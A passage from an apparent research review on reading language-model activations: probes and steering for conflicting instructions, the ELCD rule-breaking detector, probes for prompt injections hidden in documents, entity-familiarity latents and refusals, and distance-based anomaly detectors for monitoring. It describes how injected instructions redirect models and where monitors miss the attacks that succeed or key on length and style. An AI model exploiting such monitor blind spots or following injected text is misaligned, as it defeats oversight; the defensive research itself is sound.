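The covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best at this layer, but steering along it barely changed them and caused refusals and repetition. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for detection are often poor for steering. Steering strongly along this direction can produce activations that the later layers rarely receive, while barely changing whatever determines which instruction the model follows.

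Averaging may work because it strengthens what the four directions share. Suppose each has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along a common direction and the rest along a direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. Their average still has a component of 0.5 along the common direction, but its length is only about 0.66 because the separate parts shrink when averaged. Rescaling the average to length 1 raises the common component to 0.76, so the same steering strength pushes about 50% harder along the common direction.

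However, the average could also succeed without a common direction. If each direction changed only its own pair, it would fail on three-quarters of the test, while the average would contain a weaker version of all four directions and could have some effect on all four pairs. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to steer on a pair that did not contribute to the average. They tested none of the 37 such pairs in their benchmark, nor did they test the difference in means or a random direction.

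A logistic regression probe trained on all four pairs at once also steered less well than the average, although the two directions were similar. According to the researchers, the pairs with the largest differences in activation dominated the pooled probe, so it steered the others too weakly.

The figure of 0.530 combines very different results. At the best strength, compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight combinations of pair and order, and stayed near zero in the other two. The unweighted average of these eight numbers would be at least 0.59, so if the reported figures are right, the quality filter must have removed more answers from the combinations where steering worked than from the others.

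Some answers were wrongly counted as compliant. The program for the tense pair looked for past-tense verbs and, if it found none, assumed the answer was in the present tense. At strength 5, one steered answer about saving money switched to the future tense and told the user that there were no practical ways to do it, yet it was counted as following the system's demand for the present tense. The experiment still shows that a change at layer 12 can often reverse the outcome. But it covers one model and four conflicts about form, so it gives little indication of what would happen when a user asks for something that a safety rule forbids.

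### A detector that reads the finished answer

Ma and colleagues try to detect broken rules after the model has finished writing and before the user sees the answer. Their detector, ELCD, takes the last layer's activation at the final token and joins it to the average activation over the whole answer. A small neural network turns this vector into two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the score, which they call energy, is

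E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

A high energy indicates a broken rule. During training, the researchers pair an answer that obeyed the system prompt with one that broke it under pressure from a user's instruction, and minimize

loss = max(0, 1 + E(obedient answer) − E(rule-breaking answer))

The loss is zero once the rule-breaking answer's energy is at least 1 higher than the obedient answer's. For example, an obedient answer with outputs of 3 and 2 has an energy of −3.31. If the rule-breaking answer has outputs of 2.5 and 2, its energy is −2.97, which is only 0.34 higher, so the loss is 0.66 and training pushes the two energies further apart. If its outputs are 1 and 0, its energy is −1.31, which is 2 higher, so the loss is zero.

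ELCD is a supervised classifier with an unusual output, because its loss only trains the network to rank labeled answers. Ma and colleagues describe rule-breaking answers as falling into a low-probability region, but the loss does not measure probability.

They trained ELCD on eight constraint types, such as language, length and JSON format, and tested it on new examples of these types and on three task types from another benchmark. The table gives the share of acceptable answers that ELCD flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of broken constraints.

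| Model | Familiar constraint types | New constraint types |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.67% | 16.59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.27% | 10.27% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.45% | 12.89% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.70% | 18.10% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.11% | 45.00% |

The best competing detector flagged over 90% of acceptable answers for Mistral 7B on familiar types and 74% on new types. But the competitors included general detectors for malicious prompts, and a request for French instead of English isn't malicious.

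In the training data, the conflict examples include a user instruction that competes with the system prompt, while the normal examples leave the field for the user's instruction empty. Because the activations of the answer also depend on the prompt, ELCD may partly detect whether the user gave any instruction about form. Suppose a model breaks the system's rule in 97 of 100 conflict examples and there are 100 normal ones. A detector that flags every prompt with a user instruction would catch all 97 violations and flag only 3 of the 103 acceptable answers, or 2.9%. It would match ELCD's result on Mistral 7B without examining the answer.

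The results on new types are harder to explain this way, unless acceptable answers for those types also tend to come from prompts without a competing instruction. Training a classifier on the same examples, using only the text of the prompt and answer, would help show whether this explanation is right.

One of the eight supposedly conflicting instruction pairs, "exactly 10 sentences" and "at least five sentences", is compatible, because a ten-sentence answer satisfies both. A model that writes nine sentences has miscounted, but its answer is labeled in ELCD's training data as giving in to the user.

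The results also depend strongly on a minor setting, the gap required in the loss. On Llama 2 7B, raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of how well the detector ranks answers) from 99.67% to 88.62%. This is surprising because the network can make all its energies larger or smaller to suit the gap. Some of the difference may be chance, since the researchers used only one random seed.

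Even if ELCD worked perfectly, it would not show that the model registered a conflict when it read the prompt. By the end of the answer, the violation is in the text, so the activations can reflect the French words or the missing JSON brackets themselves. A model that obeys the system prompt despite a conflicting user request gets a low score by design, so a low score doesn't mean that the instructions were compatible. ELCD could still be useful for stopping bad answers, although for rules like these, the program that labeled the training data could catch them directly.

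### Instructions hidden in documents

A related line of work looks for instructions that come from neither the developer nor the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page or email, hoping that the model will carry it out when it reads the text for a user. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's activations before and after it read a document:

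change = activation after the document − activation before it

Both activations came from the last token of a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. In six models, a linear classifier trained on these changes distinguished documents containing a hidden instruction from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The training data contained only harmless instructions, while the test data also included malicious ones and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

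A strict control used the same questions in documents with hidden instructions and in clean documents. A hidden instruction might tell the model to name the capital of France, while the clean document said that readers may wonder what it is and gave the answer. In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC was 0.62 at the first layer tested and 0.58 at layer 7, but 0.99 or higher from layer 15 on. Activations in the deeper layers therefore differed between an instruction to answer a question and a mere mention of it.

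This is a fourth target, the presence of an instruction in a text that should contain none. The hidden instruction does not have to conflict with the user's, since the model could summarize an email and also name the capital of France. A second detector measured the distance between the two sets of activations, and the distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the hidden instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues were unsure whether the activations reflected the meaning of the instructions or a change in the structure of the text.

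Later work showed that a high score can mislead here. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied models that use tools over several steps. Using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, they reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for probes. They then compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run and with a harmless notice in the attacker's format. The table gives the median, across six models, of the share of harmless cases that probes flagged in applications included in the training.

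| Harmless case | Usual training data | With clean runs and harmless notices added |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attacker's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The classifier also changed between the two columns, but in a separate comparison most of the improvement came from the data. In new applications, the improved probes also raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probes. Taking the difference between two activations, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did, removes much of the earlier conversation's effect but not the effect of the document's length or format.

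A method that detects injections the model ignores can be much worse at detecting the ones it follows. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, split 2,000 attacks by whether the model had followed them and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a probe trained to detect injections reached an AUROC of 0.898 for ignored attacks but only 0.637 for followed ones. A score based on how far attention moves away from the user's instruction reached 0.691 for ignored attacks and 0.949 for followed ones. Gemma 4 26B showed the same pattern.

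One explanation is that obvious attacks are both easy to detect and easy to resist. The two groups contain different texts, so the comparison doesn't show that a given attack becomes harder to detect when it succeeds. Either way, this probe is most likely to miss the attacks that succeed, which matter most to someone running a monitor.

Ranking instructions also requires information about who wrote them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), probes for the source of a text responded more to its style than to the tags that mark its source. A model can therefore represent a hidden instruction as the user's own words if it is written in a user's style. The model then has no lower-ranking instruction to reject, even if it represents everything else correctly.

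### Is the conflict itself visible?

Zeng comes closest to the first target by measuring how much each instruction contributes to the first word of the answer. For each token in an instruction, the method takes what the attention heads copy from that token to the end of the prompt and calculates how much this raises or lowers the score of the word the model chooses. It adds up these effects over all heads and layers and all of the instruction's tokens. Zeng counts a conflict as detected if one instruction's total is positive and the other's is negative.

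This happened in 25.6% of the prompts where the system instruction contradicted the user's and in 16.4% of those where a majority contradicted a minority. An earlier abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17% for conflicts between system and user, so the result seems to depend on the version of the experiment. The measure also has no baseline from prompts without conflicts. Compatible instructions can affect a word in opposite ways too, for example if one asks for a friendly greeting and the other for a short answer. A conflict over the number of sentences may not affect the first word at all.

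Models can often identify a conflict when someone asks about it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt that required English and, later in the conversation, a request for French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When a separate prompt asked whether the instructions conflicted, the model still answered almost perfectly. Models tested on *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of contradictory requests, also often failed to mention conflicts they could detect.

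The information needed to detect the conflict was therefore available to Gemma throughout. But the question may cause the model to compare the instructions, which it might not do in an ordinary run. Kariyappa and Suh read the models' written reasoning instead of their activations, and in long conversations this reasoning often left out the system's instruction. If a model has lost track of one instruction, its activations may not represent a conflict.

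A direct test would train a probe on ordinary runs, with conflicting and compatible prompts made from the same sentences:

| System prompt | User | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English. | Answer in French. | Yes |
| Use bullet points. | Write in paragraphs. | Yes |
| Answer in English. | Write in paragraphs. | No |
| Use bullet points. | Answer in French. | No |

Every sentence appears once with a conflict and once without, so no single instruction predicts the label, and the lengths also match. The pairs that Balp-Straffon and colleagues collected would be enough to train on some conflicts and test on others. Success on the held-out conflicts would be much stronger evidence of a general conflict signal than any existing result on instructions.

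## Do activations show that the model does not know something?

A model can detect a conflict by comparing two claims, but when it lacks a fact it has nothing to compare, so a signal of ignorance must have another source. The best-studied candidate is name recognition. If the model recognizes "Michael Jordan", it can probably also state which sport he played.

### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

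*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and had each model complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. The labels therefore describe what each model can recall, though a lucky guess at a song's genre can still count as knowledge.

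They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and split them into latents with existing sparse autoencoders. Each latent got a score:

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

The score for known-entity latents reverses the subtraction. The researchers computed it separately for players, films, songs and cities, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. Suppose one latent scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on cities, while another scores 0.6 on all four. The second ranks higher because its lowest score is higher, even though its average is lower. A latent that works only for players, and so might be detecting something about athletes' names, would therefore rank low. The researchers also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

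The best latents came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers ran a check that doesn't depend on the models' answers, using 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The models tested included Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had found similar latents.

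| Share of the new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The differences go in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity latent did not activate on almost half the songs in both Gemma models. In the smaller model, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

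Unfamiliar names are also hard to predict, so the latents might only track how predictable a token is. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents and token probability on ordinary web text. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on only 0.5% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation less probable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.07. Ferrando and colleagues did find that tokens were less probable where unknown-entity latents were active.

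### Steering a model into refusing

To test whether the latents affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity latent's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question, for all four types of entity. When they instead changed the model's weights so that no component could add to the activations along this direction, refusals fell sharply.

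Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly. It also made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when it would normally have declined to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

The autoencoders were trained on activations from the base models, which had not yet had the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to refuse. The researchers suggest that this fine-tuning connected refusals to an existing familiarity signal. This is plausible, since the base model could use such a signal to predict text.

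The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to familiar ones. The reduction was significantly larger than with a random latent in nine of ten comparisons in this model and all ten in Llama, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. Steering may therefore cause refusals partly by preventing the model from retrieving a fact it has.

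The steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation. Its effect varied with strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born in Berlin. At strengths from 200 to 400 it declined to answer, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse to answer by default unless something stops it. Researchers at Anthropic traced how internal features, which are similar to SAE latents, activated or suppressed one another on individual prompts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. They received input partly from features that are active on any prompt in the chat format, and partly from features for unfamiliar names,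 which also seem to be active by default when a name appears.

When the prompt named Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude answered "Basketball". In this account, the model refuses unless features for something familiar suppress the refusal, so it does not need to detect that a fact is missing.

This arrangement can fail when a name is only partly familiar. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made Claude refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said that it could not confidently name a paper, and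 the known-answer features were inactive. The circuit apparently responds to the name, even when the model does not know the fact requested.

Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, as the account predicts, but activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan was not enough to cause a refusal. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The evidence comes from a few prompts, so it doesn't show how often half-familiar names cause false answers.

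Not every model refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that Qwen3 1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them among the 488 about matters after its training cutoff. Nearly all of those questions name a year. The model refused none of the 296 questions about earlier matters, although it got more than half of them wrong. A recent date seems to trigger refusals, but not always, since the model attempted most of the post-cutoff questions. The paper found no single latent for invented answers, which look like ordinary attempts with the fact missing.

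### Do the latents do the work in normal runs?

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined the two latents from Gemma 2 2B in the model's chat version. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the share of questions the model did not answer from 33% to 79%. The original method, which searches for stock refusal phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%, so some of the responses it counts as refusals still contain an answer or are not refusals.

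The main question was whether the latent has this effect at values that occur without steering. On ordinary questions about unknown entities, its value never exceeded 31.7, while the published steering raised it to about 118. Che and Li set it to different values at the last token of the name in 400 new questions:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Questions the model did not answer |
|---|---|
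| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but within the normal range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% |

The 1.5-point increase at the normal value could easily be due to chance. The very high value had a clear effect, but smaller than that of the published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name.

Che and Li then paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model left 45 of the first group and 86 of the second unanswered, a gap of 41. They copied the latent's value between the two prompts in each pair and measured

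installation = increase in unanswered known-entity questions / gap

removal = decrease in unanswered unknown-entity questions / gap

Both scores would be 1 if the latent fully explained the difference. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value into the known-entity prompts added only five unanswered questions, so its installation score is 5/41, or 0.12. Che and Li ran the same test on a difference in means between known and unknown entities and on a set of features that a small model uses to choose between singular and plural verbs.

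| What they copied | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 verb features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The verb features show that the method can detect strong effects where they exist. For the two published latents, none of the four effects is clearly different from zero. The sample is small, though, and the intervals reach 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent's value and 0.39 for removing the known-entity latent's value. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that either latent accounts for most of the behavior, but one of them could still account for a third of it.

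Another test changed only the name used for an entity, for example by calling the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* "BFP4F". Over 500 pairs of names, the model's accuracy on questions about the entity was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. However, the whole activation also identifies the entity, which a latent for familiarity could not do. The test therefore shows that the latent alone doesn't improve recall, but it is weaker evidence about the latent's role in refusals.

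Che and Li conclude that the latents track familiarity and can steer the model, but that each accounts for only a small part of the normal difference in behavior. In Gemma, removing the difference in means eliminated 61% of the gap in behavior, so the model seems to use information about familiarity that is present at the name and spread over more than one latent. In Llama, the difference-in-means direction was nearly sufficient to produce the behavior but hardly necessary for it, perhaps because other tokens or layers carried the same information.

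Changing activations at only a single token may also understate a direction's effect. When Che and Li tested a separate direction for refusing on instruction, setting it to zero at one token and layer lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues had blocked the unknown-entity direction throughout the model, so their large drop in refusals is compatible with the audit's small effects.

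Attempts to control refusals with other latents have also failed. In the same Gemma model, Galeone and colleagues found a latent that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar latent in Qwen3.6-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814, against 0.887 for an ordinary probe, though the difference could be chance. Steering with it did not make refusals better match what the model knew. Switching off 200 latents had a much larger effect than switching off random ones, but wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

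### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Even a perfect familiarity signal would not show whether an answer about a familiar name is correct. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured both familiarity and correctness in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked for one sentence on who or what the name was. For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name, and a language model graded those about famous athletes. Strict grading rejected any answer not judged correct, including some whose only fault was being cut off. Lenient grading allowed omissions but not major invented achievements.

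| Model size | Probe AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict | The same, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separated the names almost perfectly, although the model could not describe any famous athlete correctly five times by the strict standard. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

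Odd spelling of the invented names does not explain the result, because probes separated famous from obscure but real athletes at least as well, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more. A measure that needs no training gave similar results. It squares the activity of each neuron in a feed-forward layer, divides by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The concentration is 1 if only one of four neurons is active and 0.25 if all four are equally active. The better of this measure and a related one scored 0.95 to 1.00 across all models and kinds of name. However, famous names are easy to distinguish from invented ones, so these scores can't show whether larger models also represent finer degrees of familiarity.

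Results from two Gemma 4 models suggest that the signal depends on what the model has learned, not on how famous a name is in general. On the same Polish names, the concentration measures worked well for cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00) but less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87). The famous athletes and musicians are the most local to Poland, and the Gemma models correctly described few of the athletes.

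The harder task was to predict which famous athletes Bielik would describe correctly. Where at least eight athletes were described with errors and at least eight without, probes scored from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the grading threshold. The highest score is only suggestive, because it comes from the best of many layers and from nine athletes with errors and 33 without.

Brzezinka reports that disagreement between the five sampled answers predicted errors better than the activations did, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87. But the sampling test included the obscure and invented athletes, which the activation test left out. A method that only recognized unfamiliar names would do well on the sampling test, so the comparison doesn't show that sampling is better at finding errors about familiar people.

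### What "the model knows that it does not know" can mean

Strong evidence from several model families shows that an observer can tell from the activations whether a name is unfamiliar to the model, even before the model writes anything. The evidence that models use this information when deciding whether to answer is reasonable for some chat models, although no single latent seems responsible. The Bielik models almost never declined to answer, even about invented athletes, so a clear signal can also have hardly any effect on whether a model answers.

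There is much less evidence that models represent the absence of a particular fact. The best candidate is a latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in an earlier model, Gemma 2B. It activates on phrases such as "remains under investigation", and it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 when the model did not refuse to answer. But the questions covered both known and unknown entities, so some of that score may again come from how familiar the names were to the model.

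Models may not be able to reliably report their familiarity with a name either. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the two latents shifted its answers only slightly. If a name is unfamiliar to the model, an operator has good reason to look up a source before the model answers, but familiarity doesn't justify skipping that check.

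## Can distance from familiar activations detect anomalous inputs?

A probe for hidden instructions or unfamiliar names needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and no such examples are available for inputs that nobody anticipated. Distance-based detectors need only ordinary inputs, which are usually plentiful. They summarize the activations from a reference set of ordinary inputs and flag any new input whose activation is too far from that summary.

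### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard detector takes one activation from each reference input, computes their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new activation x by

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

As in the covariance-corrected probes, Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot. Suppose reference activations have two uncorrelated numbers that average 0, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The activation (4, 0) has a score of 4²/4 = 4, and (2, 1) has a score of 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5. In ordinary distance, (2, 1) is closer to the average, but it is more unusual because reference activations rarely have a second number that far from 0.

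*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out that if the reference activations follow a bell curve in all dimensions, a larger distance always means a less probable activation. The paper fitted such a curve at every layer of BERT, an early language model.

Working without labels makes detection less accurate, and the loss grows with the number of dimensions. The average squared distance of the reference inputs equals the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. If the activations follow a bell curve, the squared distances have a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose anomalous inputs differ from the reference inputs only by a shift of five standard deviations along one direction. The shift adds only 25 to the average squared distance, so the AUROC is about 0.58. A probe along that direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

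Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for image classifiers. They computed a separate average for each class of training image, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an image by its distance from the nearest average. A 2021 variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance from the training set as a whole:

relative distance = squared distance from the nearest class − squared distance from the whole training set

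An image that is odd in a way unrelated to the classes is far from both, so the subtraction removes much of that oddness's effect on the score. Both versions assume that all classes vary in the same way, but *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) found that covariance differs among the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image collection by more than chance would explain.

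The bell-curve assumption can also fail badly. If half the reference inputs have a value near −3 and half near 3, an input at 0 is at the average and gets a distance of zero, although no reference input is close to it. Nearest-neighbor detectors avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest reference inputs. A related score, the local outlier factor, compares how densely reference inputs surround the new input with how densely they surround its neighbors. Deep SVDD, one of the baselines in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), trains a small neural network to map reference inputs close to a fixed point, then uses a new input's distance from that point as its score.

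### When averaging hides the anomaly

A text has one activation per token, so a detector has to combine them or choose one. In 2023, Jie Ren and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to text generation, averaging the activations over all tokens. They wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs because a summarization model trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

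*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how averaging can fail. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot distinguish them.

Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several directions w, and for each of them a token with activation z gets the weight

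weight = exp(β w·z) / (sum of exp(β w·z) over all tokens in the text)

where β controls how strongly the weights favor tokens that score high along w. The detector projects the weighted average onto w and compares it with the same quantity computed over all the reference texts:

d² = sum over directions of (projection for this text − projection for the reference texts)²

For example, if w = (1, 1) and β = 1, a familiar text whose two tokens have projections of 2 and −2 gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Their weighted average, 1.93, is the reference value. If both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a projection of 0, their weighted average is 0, and the squared difference from the reference is 1.93², or about 3.7. When β is 0, all tokens have equal weight, and the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance if there are as many directions as dimensions.

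Training minimizes the distances of the reference texts. Minimizing them alone would shrink every w to zero, so the training objective also includes a term −log‖w‖² for each direction, which decreases as w gets longer.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a summarization model, using BBC articles from the XSUM dataset as the reference for familiar text. The table gives the AUROC for detecting four other kinds of text from the input's activations. The last column gives the average share of unfamiliar texts that a detector misses at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

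| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chats | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.988 | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis, plain average | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 4.7% |

All the detectors identify chats and Reddit posts as unfamiliar, so the improvement comes mainly from news by other publishers, which is the most realistic test. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a summary is under the model that wrote it, had an AUROC of only 0.417 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model was thus typically more confident in its summaries of these articles than in those of BBC articles, and its activations helped identify the articles as unfamiliar when its output probabilities did not. AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller in English-to-French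 translation, where it missed 70.4% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method.

### How much of the signal is length?

Differences in length can distort these detectors' results, as they can with probes. Chats, for example, are usually shorter than news articles. Saghir tested for this with detectors that use an activation's trajectory, which is how it changes from layer to layer. Two of them adapt published scores for generated answers. D²HScore measures the activations' spread and their drift across layers, and TV-Score measures how much the distance from the reference fluctuates between layers. The detector that Saghir studied most closely computes nine features of the trajectory, such as how sharply the activation changes direction between layers, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from those of 200–250 normal inputs.

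To control for length, Saghir grouped the inputs by number of tokens and drew the same number of normal and anomalous inputs from each group. The table gives the AUROC on Qwen3-0.6B before and after this matching.

| Anomalous inputs | D²HScore, adapted | TV-Score, adapted | Nine-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
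| Toxic chats | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |

The adapted D²HScore appeared to detect spam extremely well, but it performed close to chance once the texts were matched for length. Length can also hide a signal, since the adapted TV-Score became useful for spam only after matching. Matching discards inputs, so the two numbers in each cell come from somewhat different sets of texts and aren't perfectly comparable. In the nine-feature analysis, only 30% of the spam data remained.

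### Useful features and a backward score

The nine-feature distance tends to rank toxic inputs as more normal than non-toxic ones, scoring below 0.5 on both toxic chats and hate speech, with or without matching. It scored 0.444 on new hate-speech data and 0.457 on toxic chats, while a trained classifier using the same features scored 0.644 and 0.656.

The explanation is that distance from the reference depends on two things. Take a single feature, with reference mean μ and a group of inputs with mean m. Write each input as x = m + e, where e averages zero over the group. Then

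(x − μ)² = (m − μ)² + 2(m − μ)e + e²

Averaging over the group removes the middle term and turns e² into the group's variance:

average squared distance = (displacement of the group's center)² + variance within the group

Suppose the reference has mean 0 and variance 1, and the anomalies have mean 0.6 and variance 0.25. The average squared distance from the reference mean is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 for anomalies and 0 + 1 = 1 for normal inputs. The anomalies have a different center, but they vary so little that they are closer to the reference mean on average than normal inputs are.

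If both groups follow bell curves, the distance gets an AUROC of about 0.45. A classifier that knows anomalies tend to have higher values can use x itself and gets 0.70. This is much like the pattern in the hate-speech data. With several features, the formula is the same except that Σ⁻¹ weights both terms:

average d² = (ν − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

Here ν and C are the group's mean and covariance, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the new hate-speech data, the displaced center made the average squared distance 0.38 higher for hate speech than for normal inputs, but the smaller spread made it 2.08 lower. For spam, both terms were higher than for normal inputs.

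An average does not determine how individual inputs rank, so Saghir also changed the spread by moving the anomalous points towards or away from their own center until they were as spread out as the normal points. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chats. The same change would raise it from 0.45 to 0.55 in the worked example. For spam, where the anomalies had been more spread out than normal messages, the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. Spread therefore accounts for much of the ranking in these cases, but the adjustment needs labels, so it can't fix a detector in use.

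Saghir does not establish why toxic inputs vary less. It may be because insults resemble one another, while non-toxic messages can be about anything. If so, the problem could affect any detector that uses a broad reference set to find a narrow class of inputs, which is common in monitoring.

The reversal also appeared in two datasets for which Saghir fixed the method in advance. The AUROC was 0.435 for ironic tweets and 0.467 for toxic comments on news sites, where a first round had been inconclusive. A nearest-neighbor distance also ranked the ironic tweets backward. However, of ten other datasets, five had AUROCs clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters.

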